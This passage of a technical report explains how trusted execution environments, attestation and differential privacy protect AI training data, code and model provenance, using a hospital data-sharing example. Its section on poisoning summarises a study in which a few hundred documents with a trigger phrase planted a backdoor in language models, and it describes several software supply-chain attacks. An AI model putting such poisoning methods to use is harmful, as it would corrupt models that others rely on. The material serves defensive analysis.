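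1. The TEE starts from a public image with a known measurement, and the Enclave Client starts the sandbox.
2. A program in the sandbox downloads the source and the build instructions and reports their hash before it runs any of them. The Enclave Client accepts this hash only once, so a malicious script cannot replace it later.
3. The build runs. From this point the Enclave Client treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
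4. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished program. Lying here is pointless, because users compare the hash with the file they receive.
5. The hardware signs the image's measurement together with both hashes. The signed statement goes into a transparency log, and the TEE shuts down.

The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon technology that depends on Amazon's hypervisor and add-on cards, so its users have to trust Amazon more than they would with TDX or SEV-SNP. The prototype built five Debian packages that were still unreproducible, as well as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, with no changes to their source. Starting a TEE took about 42 seconds. Building the whole set of test projects then took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14% more than the 1 hour 22 minutes it took on an ordinary server. With a hardened sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system, it took 2 hours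 14 minutes, or 62% more than on the ordinary server. Most of the added time therefore comes from the sandbox, which protects the record from the build, rather than from the TEE.

The two methods can also be used together. If TEEs from three chip makers run the same reproducible build and all get the same hash, a user is safe as long as at least one of the makers is trustworthy, even if the user doesn't know which.

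Cryptography could in principle replace the hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to compiling source code into a binary. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) considers such proofs impractical for a complete software build, because the work a proof requires grows with the computation it covers.

### Kettle and the first image

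Attestable builds do not establish who built the image that runs the build. If a company supplies that image's measurement and nobody can recompute it, users again have to trust the company's number. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image with a reproducible build, but leave that to future work.

Kettle, an open-source build tool, includes it. Arko and Asad (2026) explain the design in *Kettle*. Both work for Confidential AI, which develops Kettle and sells systems of this kind. Their paper contains no speed measurements.

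A Kettle build begins with a lockfile, a list that fixes the version and hash of every dependency. Kettle hashes the source, the lockfile, each dependency and the compiler, then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. This is the input manifest. Changing one byte of any input changes the root. The tree also lets a developer prove that a particular library was among the inputs without revealing the others.

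Kettle then runs the build in a fresh CVM, after checking the dependencies against their hashes. When the build finishes, it hashes the output and writes a provenance record in the standard SLSA format. The record contains the manifest, the hashes of the output and a nonce from whoever requested the build. Kettle puts the record's hash in the free field of the attestation report, followed by the nonce:

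free field = SHA-256(provenance record) || nonce

Because the processor signs the free field, Kettle needs no signing key of its own, and an intruder in the build has none to steal. Someone who receives the program makes three checks:

1. The report's signature leads back to AMD or Intel, its measurement is on the checker's list of accepted Kettle releases, and the nonce is the expected one. A modified copy of Kettle fails here.
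2. The hash of the provenance record matches the free field. A forged record fails.
3. The hash of the program matches the one in the record. A program that somebody swapped after the build fails.

The hospital group would add a comparison of its own, between the source version in the record and the version its auditors read.

Kettle's CVM image doesn't depend on what it will build, so Confidential AI can produce it once per release, as a reproducible build. Anyone can then rebuild the image from the published source and calculate the measurement for the list in the first check. Making a build reproducible is hard, but it only has to be done for this one image, and every program built with it benefits.

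The checker's own compiler remains a risk. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles and into new versions of itself, even when all their source code is clean. Kettle reduces this risk by using StageX, a set of build tools that people can build up from source.

Kettle still lacks the inner sandbox, which Arko and Asad list as planned. They argue that the chain of signatures holds without it. That is true against a dishonest cloud operator, but Kettle protects less well against the code it is building, because the build scripts share a CVM with the program that records them. A script that gained control of the CVM could alter the provenance record before Kettle hashed it, and the hardware would sign the altered record.

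### When the source must stay secret

The developer may regard the training code as a trade secret. Kettle can hide the code from the cloud operator. The CVM attests first, and the developer then sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the CVM. But the hospital group still can't audit the code, because the group isn't allowed to see it.

Imamura, who works for a Japanese confidential computing company, proposes running the audit in a TEE as well. A public auditing program reads the secret source, checks it and has the hardware sign the verdict. The hospital group receives two signed statements, here without some optional inputs:

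build = (hash of source, hash of build settings, measurement of program)

audit = (hash of source, hash of build settings, audit settings, verdict)

If the first two values agree and the measurement matches that of the running CVM, the running program came from source code that received this verdict. The prototype covers only the audit half, running Bandit, a scanner for common security faults, on a Python script inside SGX.

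Such a verdict is only as reliable as the audit behind it. A scan that finds no known fault does not show that the program handles patient records as agreed. The developer could also run many audits and present only the favorable ones, so Imamura advises the party relying on the result to prescribe the audit settings in advance. The audit may miss libraries that the program loads only at runtime, so the CVM has to measure them separately.

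### Harmful code with valid evidence

Two attacks in 2026 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, show that a program can have a correct build record and still be unsafe. In May, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of the TanStack project, each with a valid build record, or provenance. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the group that maintains the provenance format, describes how they did it. The attackers proposed a change to the project, and an automatic test ran their code with the project's own privileges. The code planted files in a cache that the next release build also used. During that build, it stole the token that identified the build to the signing service. The attack later spread to packages of the AI company Mistral, among others.

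SLSA attributes the failure to weak isolation between builds. Running each build in a fresh TEE, with no shared cache and no signing credentials inside, would have closed this route.

An attestable build would not have stopped the attack on Red Hat in June. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that an intruder used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to push malicious code into several source repositories, bypassing review. Red Hat's normal pipeline then built and published at least 32 packages from that code. The packages' provenance was accurate, and an attestable build would have recorded the malicious source just as accurately, in a record signed by the hardware.

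A hospital group that accepts only the source version its auditors read would reject such a build of the training program itself. Dependencies are harder to check because few auditors can read them all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing every unnecessary one and auditing the rest. Building from the repository at least forces attackers to put malicious code there, where reviewers might notice it. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package found on many Linux systems, the malicious file was in the release archive but not in the repository. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attestable build would have forced the attacker to put it in the repository. When someone finds a malicious dependency, the logged records show which programs contain it, so the hospital group can remove those programs' measurements from its key broker's policy.

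## How can a data provider share data without giving it away?

The hospital group can let the developer train a model on its patient records without handing over a readable copy if a key broker releases the key only to the audited training program.

Approving the program is not enough, because even honest software can reveal too much if somebody runs it often enough or collects too many of its outputs. The hospital group has to fix four terms before it uploads anything:

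| Term | In the hospital example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted code | One version of the training program, in an image with a known measurement | The key broker, which compares measurements before releasing the key |
| Permitted outputs | The final weights and one accuracy score, but no logs or sample records | The audited program, which handles the records in readable form |
| Number of uses | One training run | A counter that the cloud operator can't reset |
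| Retention | 30 days | The key broker, which erases the key |

### Terms that travel with the data

Google runs a system in production that covers all four terms. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a version that gathers statistics from phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes one that trains models for Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android. Each phone is a data provider and attaches an access policy to whatever it uploads. In the Gboard version, the policy contains the full text of a Python training program and the measurements of the software that may run it. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, gives decryption keys only to CVMs that match the policy.

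Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public transparency log, so Google can't secretly give one phone a looser policy than the rest. In the original design, *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the phone also compares the policy with its owner's settings. The phone checks only the key service's attestation. The key service later checks the training machines' attestations on the phone's behalf, so training can start days after the phone has gone offline.

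The program controls what leaves the TEE. In an example policy from Daly and colleagues, the program computes the privacy loss (explained below) of the planned run and stops with an error if the loss exceeds 0.58. Publishing the policy also publishes the program, so anyone can read this check. The developer can still load private settings at runtime, such as a secret method of preparing each user's text. Auditors then have to confirm that the public code limits the privacy loss whatever those settings contain.

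A limit on the number of uses requires a counter that nobody can turn back. Google's key service keeps its counters and its decryption keys in the same in-memory database, so an operator who wipes the counters by restarting the service also loses the keys. A program recovering from a crash must also avoid publishing the same round's model twice. Suppose it publishes a partly trained model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but resuming from an earlier state would publish the model from round 200 again with different random noise. The two copies together would reveal more about the data than either one alone.

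Retention is the weakest of the four. The key service erases expired keys, but it relies on a clock that the operator controls, and Cheu and colleagues state that outsiders cannot verify the expiry. Phones refuse keys that seem to have expired or not to be valid yet, which gives the operator a reason to keep the clock right until it has all the data it wants. The hospital group can run its own key broker and delete the key itself, but this does not delete copies in CVMs that are still running.

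### Clean rooms for several providers

Several hospital groups can pool their records in the same way. Each group encrypts its data and keeps its own key, and the CVM can start training only after every group's broker has approved the same program. Products that package this arrangement are called data clean rooms.

In Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a written specification lists the data sources, the places where results may go, the permitted programs and the outside connections. A governance service records these rules on a distributed ledger, and the participants or administrators can amend them by consensus or by vote. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes this arrangement and proposes a rival design that seals the rules inside the CVM and includes them in its attested state, so nobody can change them afterward. Changeable rules are convenient when a program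 needs a security fix, but if a hospital group loses a vote, a program it doesn't know might read its records unless its own key broker still requires the old measurement.

Medical clean rooms often hide the developer's model as well as the patients' data. According to Microsoft's *Accelerating healthcare AI innovation with Zero Trust technology*, the company BeeKeeperAI used Intel's SGX in 2021 to run a developer's model on patient data from two institutions without the developer seeing the data, the institutions seeing the model, or BeeKeeperAI seeing either. In a 2025 announcement on Business Wire, two American medical schools, Icahn and Morehouse, said they would use BeeKeeperAI's product to let developers test heart failure models on real patient data, but the announcement contains no results.

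A hospital that can't inspect a model has to restrict the model's outputs. If the model could return free text, it could copy out a patient's file. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, far too little to hold a file. But a developer who may run a thousand tests receives a thousand scores, which together can carry much more, so the limit on uses matters here too.

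### When the data stay where they are

Federated learning trains a model without collecting the records in one place. A central server sends each participant a copy of the model. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, called updates. The server averages these into a new model, and the cycle repeats.

Banks have tried this for detecting fraud. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran experiments with 13 financial institutions on ten million artificial transactions. Swift (2025) reports that the federated model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) had described a plan to put the central server in a TEE, but Swift's announcement mentions only "privacy-enhancing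 technologies". The trial is therefore evidence for sharing data, but not specifically for protected hardware. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) found that a federated model beat every bank's own model and performed nearly as well as one trained on all the data in one place. Banks whose data contained mainly one type of fraud became much better at recognizing another.

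Model updates can reveal the records they were computed from, even if those records never leave the data provider. Mo and colleagues describe attacks in which the server's operator uses the updates to reconstruct training data or infer private attributes. A server running inside a TEE can hide individual updates from its operator and release only the average.

The participants may also cheat. A hospital could skip an agreed data-cleaning step or train on half its records to save money, and the server would still receive a normal-looking update. Running each hospital's training in a TEE helps, but the hospital owns the machine and might extract a secret key from the TEE through a side channel, an indirect leak such as the timing of memory accesses. The hospital could then sign forged updates with that key.

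*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd et al., 2024) proposes TEEs that contain no secrets worth stealing. After each step, the chip's separate security processor signs a record with hashes of the step's inputs, code and outputs, using a key that never enters the TEE's memory. An auditor checks that the output of each step matches the input of the next. If a hospital changes its dataset between rounds, or the server leaves out one hospital's update, the records no longer match. Checking the records for 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds.

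The full design needs a firmware change from AMD, so the prototype imitates the security processor in software, which is slightly less secure. The prototype slowed training by less than 12% in tests with up to four participants and models of up to 124 million parameters. It does not hide the model from the participants, and it cannot detect whether a dataset was poisoned before training.

Google has moved from training on phones to uploading encrypted training data from them. In the older system, a phone could take part only while it was charging and on Wi-Fi. During 38 days of training a Japanese keyboard model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Most of the others never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. The newer system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

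Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because Google now defines the term by phone owners' control over their data rather than by where the training happens. Moving training from the phones into TEEs does make privacy depend more on the hardware. Someone who broke the TEEs would find the phones' training data, while an attacker on the old server would have found only updates.

### What the finished model reveals

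The developer is supposed to receive the model, so encryption can't protect anything the model has memorized. Models tend to memorize unusual records. If only one patient in the hospital group takes a certain combination of five drugs, asking the model the right question might reveal the rest of that patient's file.

Even a simple statistic can expose one person's data, as an example from Cheu and colleagues shows. Suppose a program in a TEE takes 100 uploads, counts how many groups each person belongs to, and reports the 83rd-lowest count. The operator wants to know whether Alice belongs to one group or two. It can't read her upload, but it can mix it with 99 fake ones, 82 with one group and 17 with two. The program then reports 1 if Alice belongs to one group and 2 if she belongs to two, so the operator learns her count even though the TEE has worked perfectly.

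Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from an output, even someone who controls everybody else's data. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a patient's presence in the data can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether the patient was there. To limit the privacy loss during training, the program caps how much each person's data can influence an update and adds random noise in proportion to the cap. Every further use of the same person's data adds to the loss, so the policy should include the number of uses.

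The noise reduces accuracy, but less so for large datasets, because it only has to hide one person's data, however many others there are. In Gboard, the TEEs reduced the noise needed by letting the program plan when to use each phone's data. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 used per round, it could run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any upload, so no phone's data was used more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the old system, one phone could take part eight times, and the same privacy would have needed almost twice as much noise.

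Google then compared an English model from the new system with the one in its product, on 3.5 million phones each. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions were about the same. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and its privacy loss was 0.215 instead of 0.641.

Those figures use a related measure called zCDP, which shrinks faster than ε. With the standard conversion and δ set to one in ten billion, ε fell from about 8.3 to 4.7. An ε of 4.7 still allows one person's data to make some result roughly 100 times more likely. Real leaks are usually far smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee is modest, even with millions of participants and a model of at most 10 million parameters.

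The hospital group would have a harder time. If 40 of its patients took a certain pair of drugs, noise large enough to hide any one patient might also hide the drug interaction the developer wants the model to learn. The group also has to define "one person's data". Cheu and colleagues count each upload separately, so someone who uploads every week has less protection than ε indicates. Similarly, a hospital that counted each visit separately would give the least protection to the patients who visit most often.

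Differential privacy limits what the published results reveal, but not what the operator sees while the program runs. Google's operators can tell which encrypted uploads go into each round, and Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet prevent leaks through message lengths, timing or memory access patterns.

### Bad data in a sealed box

The developer, in turn, worries that the encrypted records may be false, unlawfully collected or poisoned. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants training examples that change how the model behaves. Some attacks create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

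An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 documents did not reliably have this effect. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

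The backdoor in this experiment was fairly harmless, and more complicated behavior or much larger models might require more documents. Still, the result undermines the idea that a big dataset dilutes a small amount of poisoned data. If the result also holds for patient records, one dishonest employee at one hospital could plant a backdoor in a model trained on millions of files from many hospitals.

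Sherman (2025) points out in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that encryption and access controls do not remove poisoned examples, which have to be filtered out. Confidential computing can make the problem worse, because a developer who is not allowed to look through the records cannot notice anything odd in them.

The two sides can agree on a filter and run it inside the TEE before training. Guo and colleagues did this with a program that removes toxic text. It took 257 seconds per participant and added 2% to the training time, and the signed records showed that nobody had skipped it. But such a filter catches only the problems it was written to detect. It would pass a file that wrongly lists a penicillin allergy as "none", because many accurate files contain the same entry.

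Differential privacy offers little help against a group of poisoned records. Its guarantee covers one person's data, and for 250 fake patient records the factor e^ε in that guarantee becomes e^(250ε), which is too large to provide useful protection.

### Records that start before the TEE

A dataset hash in the CVM's evidence identifies the bytes that went into training. The developer needs records from earlier in the supply chain to learn where those bytes came from.

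The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each data source with its version, origin (such as a web address or a data broker), checksum and size, and every change made during preparation. If the hospital group signs the manifest, it can't later swap a file or deny having supplied it. The Coalition wants the same records for validation and fine-tuning data.

A group of technology and media companies maintains the C2PA standard, which defines signed manifests, called content credentials, for photos, videos and other media. A camera can sign a picture when it takes it, and editing programs can add signed entries for later changes. The record then starts close to the event, but a camera will also sign a photo of a staged scene or a screen. Many websites strip the credentials from uploaded files, so a picture without them is not necessarily suspicious.

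Patient records have no equivalent of the signing camera. A nurse or doctor usually types the information into a form, and the signature that the hospital adds later that day protects whatever they typed, including any mistakes.

Licenses and consent have the same weakness. The hospital group can sign a statement that its patients agreed to the use of their records for training, and attach hashes of the consent forms. The developer can verify that the group made the statement, but not that the patients signed the forms or understood them. The statement is still useful because, if it turns out to be false, the developer can show who made it. Checking whether it is true requires auditing the hospital group. Sherman advises organizations to "know your supplier", which includes checking how data sellers protect their data.

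### The Mercor breach

Mercor hires specialists, such as radiologists and corporate lawyers, to produce training data for AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On March 30, 2026, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, the company traced the breach to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Attackers had inserted malicious code into the library, and security researchers said the code was designed to collect credentials on a large scale.

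The samples that Lapsus$ posted included internal Slack messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The stolen data also appear to include identity documents and recordings of faces and voices. Mercor has confirmed the breach, but not the authenticity of the samples or the amount of data taken. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it is unclear how much of the material was training data for clients. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, and Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor eventually lost Meta's business because of the breach.

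Confidential computing could have protected Mercor's finished datasets. If Mercor had encrypted each one and let a key broker release the key only to the client's attested training program, a thief with stolen passwords could not have read the files, because a password does not produce a valid attestation.

Confidential computing would have done much less for data that people were still working on. Contractors have to read and write the examples, and recruiters have to watch the interviews, so readable copies exist on ordinary computers. Slack messages and support tickets are also meant for people to read. Mercor could have checked identity documents inside a TEE and then deleted them, leaving less to steal.

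Whether a TEE would have stopped the malicious library depends on how Mercor handled updates. A key broker that released decryption keys only to an older, audited image would have withheld them from an image containing the altered LiteLLM. But if Mercor had approved the new version as a routine update, the malicious code would have run inside the TEE with access to the decrypted data. Blocking unnecessary network connections might then have kept the data from leaving.

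The breach also led to at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Some allegations concern Mercor's own conduct rather than the theft. Plaintiffs say it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and that it trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor disputes the claims. If they are true, a TEE would not have prevented this conduct, because Mercor and its clients would have been authorized users of the data.

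## Can a model be tied to the data and code that produced it?

When the developer delivers a file of weights to the clinic chain, it may state that it trained them on the hospital group's records with the agreed program. Nothing in the file confirms this, and the developer's signature shows only who signed it. Property attestation provides the evidence. A program in a TEE carries out one operation, such as training, and hashes all the inputs and outputs. The hardware then signs all the hashes together. The clinic chain can hash the weights it received and check that the result appears in the same signed statement as the hash of the records.

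The claim and its evidence have this general form:

outputs = operation(inputs)

evidence = signature(measurement of the TEE, operation, hashes of inputs, hashes of outputs)

Because the statement contains hashes and not the files themselves, the developer can show it to the clinic chain without revealing any patient records.

### Laminator

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that lists a model's training data, intended use and test scores. Readers have to take its contents on trust. Hugging Face partly addresses this by computing a model's score and signing it, but the developer has to hand over the model, and the service covers only the scores that Hugging Face can compute.

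*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first system that backs model card entries with hardware attestations. The system runs in Intel's SGX. A Python script called a measurer hashes each input file while reading it into protected memory, so the operator can't swap the file between hashing and use. The measurer then runs the computation and hashes the result. SGX signs that hash together with the measurement of the script. The verifier keeps a list of the claims each measurer is approved to support, so a script certified to compute accuracy can't be used to attest to how a model was trained.

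Laminator covers claims about data, training, testing and use. A measurer can attest the share of women in a dataset, or that a model was trained on a given dataset with a given architecture and settings. It can attest a model's accuracy, its fairness between groups, or its resistance to inputs designed to fool it. It can also attest that a particular model produced a particular answer to a given question.

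These claims are more useful together. One attestation might link a model's hash to a training set, and another the same hash to an accuracy of 86%. The clinic chain still needs to know what the test set was, because the developer could have written an easy one. Duddu and colleagues therefore add certificates in which outside bodies state, for example, that a certain hash belongs to a well-known benchmark.

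Attesting a training run added at most 0.32% to its duration, but the models were small classifiers with 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters, and they ran on the CPU alone. Training a model with fewer than 2 million parameters to sort film reviews into positive and negative took 59 hours. The relative overhead was much larger for attesting individual answers. The smallest model answered in less than a millisecond, and attestation added about 30 milliseconds. Creating a signing key inside the TEE, attesting that key once and signing each answer with it reduced the added time to 0.88 milliseconds.

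Laminator can't handle a modern language model because it runs the whole computation inside an SGX program. Language models need GPUs, and their datasets may not fit in protected memory.

### PAL\*M's definitions

PAL\*M, which some of the same researchers presented in January 2026, extends the method to language models. It uses a CVM on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. Chantasantitam and colleagues define what the CVM must hash for each operation:

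| Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Raw dataset | Processed dataset |
| Training | Dataset, model architecture, training settings, tokenizer | Trained model |
| Fine-tuning | Existing model, tokenizer, settings, type of change, dataset | Adapted model |
| Quantization | Existing model, tokenizer, settings, type of change | Compressed model |
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test dataset | Score |
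| Single inference | Question, model, tokenizer | Answer |
| Chat session | Latest question, model, tokenizer | Answer and full history of the session |

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, and quantization stores its weights with fewer bits to save memory. PAL\*M treats both as cases of one general operation. An identifier selects the method from a fixed list, and the confidential virtual machine (CVM) also hashes this identifier so that nobody can pass off one method as another. If an operation uses the GPU, the evidence must also include the GPU's attestation.

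The developer could clean the hospital group's records, fine-tune a downloaded model on them and test the result, with an attestation for each step. The output hash in the cleaning attestation should match the dataset hash in the fine-tuning attestation, and the fine-tuned model's hash should appear in both the fine-tuning and evaluation attestations. Other systems, such as Atlas, collect attestations like these into one record.

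### From request to evidence

In PAL\*M's protocol, the party that requests an operation and the party that later checks the evidence can be different. In the example, the developer makes the request and the clinic chain checks it:

1. The cloud operator starts a CVM from PAL\*M's image, and the TDX module measures the image.
2. The developer sends the name of the operation, a value called the challenge, and the inputs or the places to download them from. The operator saves these on its disk, where it could still alter them.
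3. The CVM reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them there. The hash therefore covers the data the CVM received, including any alterations.
4. The CVM runs the operation, using the GPU where necessary, and hashes the outputs.
5. It ties the operation's name, the challenge and all the hashes to its attestation report through the free field.
6. The quoting enclave turns the report into a signed quote, and the developer passes the quote to the clinic chain.

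The clinic chain checks the signature and compares the measurements of the CVM's image and the GPU with their reference values. It can hash the weights itself, but it needs a reference value for the dataset from somebody it trusts. The natural choice is the hospital group, which can publish the hash of its records without publishing the records.

The clinic chain may receive the quote months after the run, so it can't supply a fresh random number for the challenge. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest using a timestamp instead. For single answers, they still prefer a random number, because a provider could otherwise ask the model the same question many times and show only the best answer. A verifier can publish random numbers that expire, or accept only attestations of complete chat sessions.

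The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a simplified model of a protocol for possible attacks. They confirmed that an attacker who controls the disk, the network and the hypervisor could not forge an accepted quote or learn the signing keys. The analysis assumes the hardware works as described. It also treats the CVM and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so it does not cover an operator who substitutes a different GPU.

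### Data that change after the check

If the whole dataset fits in protected memory, the CVM can load it, hash it once and start training, since the operator can't alter it there. Some datasets are too large for this. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, takes up more than 800 GB, while the CVM in PAL\*M's experiments had 128 GB of memory. Common machine-learning libraries handle such datasets by leaving the file on disk and fetching each record when the program needs it.

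Hashing the whole file before training does not protect the data if the operator can change the disk. The confidential virtual machine (CVM) could hash the file correctly and begin training, and the operator could then replace record 40,000 on the disk just before the program fetches it. The evidence would contain the hash of the original file, although the model was trained on altered data. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. To prevent it, the CVM has to hash each record as it fetches it for training.

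Training programs usually read their data in random order, because a fixed order can bias the model. Combining the records' hashes in a chain, like the one in a CVM's launch measurement, would give a different final value for every order, so the hospital group could not publish a reference value in advance.

PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead. A multiset is a collection in which the order of the items doesn't matter but the number of copies does. The hash of a multiset M is a product:

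MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b) mod q

Here b is a record, h(b) is a number computed from b with an ordinary hash function, M_b is the number of times b occurs in M, and q is a large prime. The CVM keeps one running product and multiplies it by h(b) whenever it fetches a record b, so it needs hardly any memory.

Suppose q is 101 and three records have the hashes 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. If the program reads them in the order 30, 7, 12, the running values are 30, 8 and 96, so the final result is the same. If the operator changes the last record so that its hash is 31, the product is 2,604 and the remainder is 79. With such a small modulus, an attacker could easily find other records that give 96, such as three with the hashes 7, 6 and 60. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, and its security depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody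 knows how to solve efficiently for numbers of that size on ordinary computers.

Ignoring the order would let the operator choose the sequence in which the model sees the data, which can affect how fairly the finished model treats different groups. For example, the operator could return record 3 when the program asks for record 2, and later return record 2 in place of record 3, without changing the product. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the index the program asked for. If the operator swaps these records, the CVM hashes the text of record 3 with the number 2. That combination does not occur in the original dataset, so the final value no longer matches.

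Training often reads the data several times, which changes the product. After two complete passes, every record has been multiplied in twice, so the result is the square of the original value. In the small example, 96² leaves a remainder of 25. A verifier who knew the number of passes could calculate this from the published value, but the result of a run that stopped partway through a pass would not match any such power. Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the program to read every record exactly once. Their fine-tuning runs fit this rule, since each measured about 51,800 records from a dataset of roughly that size. For programs that read only part of a dataset, they suggest a Merkle tree, which lets the CVM check each record separately but takes more work per record as the dataset grows.

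If the hospital group has published only an ordinary hash of its file, PAL\*M has a separate operation that reads the dataset, computes both kinds of hash and attests that they belong to the same data. The operation took 337.5 seconds on one hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. At that rate, the full collection would take more than nine hours, but nobody would have to repeat the work for later training runs.

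### What the evidence costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues report the added time as a share of the total running time:

| Operation | What they ran | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | One hundredth of BookCorpus | 0.44% | 37.64% |
| Training | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning | Three models, 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | 0.10–0.19% | 1.40–2.27% |
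| Quantization | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.81%, no dataset | – |
| Evaluation, multiple-choice questions | The same three models | 0.93–2.46% | 7.69–11.24% |
| Evaluation, translation | The same three models | 0.13–0.40% | 0.17–0.50% |
| Single inference | The same three models | 45.52–66.43%, no stored dataset | – |
| Chat session, 50 prompts | The same three models | 3.77–11.39%, no stored dataset | – |

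Attestation's 66% share of the total time means that a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B took about three times as long, 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5. Hashing took 27 of the 43.3 seconds, presumably almost all of it on the model's 15 GB of weights. In a chat session, the CVM hashes the weights once for all 50 prompts, so the share falls sharply.

The paper's abstract gives the overhead for common operations as under 11%. Two results, both for Llama-3.1-8B, are slightly higher, at 11.24% for the multiple-choice evaluation from disk and 11.39% for the chat session.

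Reading from disk adds more overhead because the multiset hash takes between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with the record. This hardly matters when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but it is significant for preprocessing, which takes only about 4. A faster multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the hashing overhead by 47% in one test. However, its timing depends on the data and could leak information about private records, so the researchers recommend it only for public datasets.

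All these figures compare PAL\*M with the same work in an ordinary CVM, so they exclude the slowdown from the CVM itself. None of the datasets needed more than 5.5 GB of memory, so the CVM could have held any of them in memory. The disk results therefore measure the overhead of the multiset hash, but they do not test PAL\*M on a dataset too large for the CVM's memory.

### Tampering inside the CVM

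In PAL\*M, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program can alter the weights in memory after the CVM has hashed them, and the quote will still contain the old hash. Researchers have found such flaws in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries. An attacker could also redirect a customer's question to a smaller, cheaper model in the same CVM.

A later paper from the group, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), describes a defense called EVOLVE. A modified compiler changes the program so that every jump whose destination is computed at run time, and nearly every write to memory, first passes through a monitor in the CVM's firmware. The monitor checks whether the code making the write belongs to the operation the user requested. If it doesn't, the monitor clears a flag,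 which the hardware signs together with the hashes, so a verifier can see that something interfered with the run.

The prototype runs only on the CPU, with decision trees and small neural networks of at most 29 MB. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. EVOLVE can't yet protect the training runs that PAL\*M attests. Its monitor doesn't detect GPU writes, and its programs run directly on the firmware, without the operating system kernel that NVIDIA's driver needs.

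### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs of each training step can tie a model to its data without trusted hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the methods and measures several of them.

The developer first commits to the data and the weights by publishing short fingerprints, so that it can't change them later without detection. It then has to show that every calculation in the step was correct. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol checks a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the developer answers with a simple polynomial, and the remaining problem shrinks by half. A false sum has almost no chance of passing every round. Other functions in the network are hard to express as sums, so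 for these the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a published table of correct pairs.

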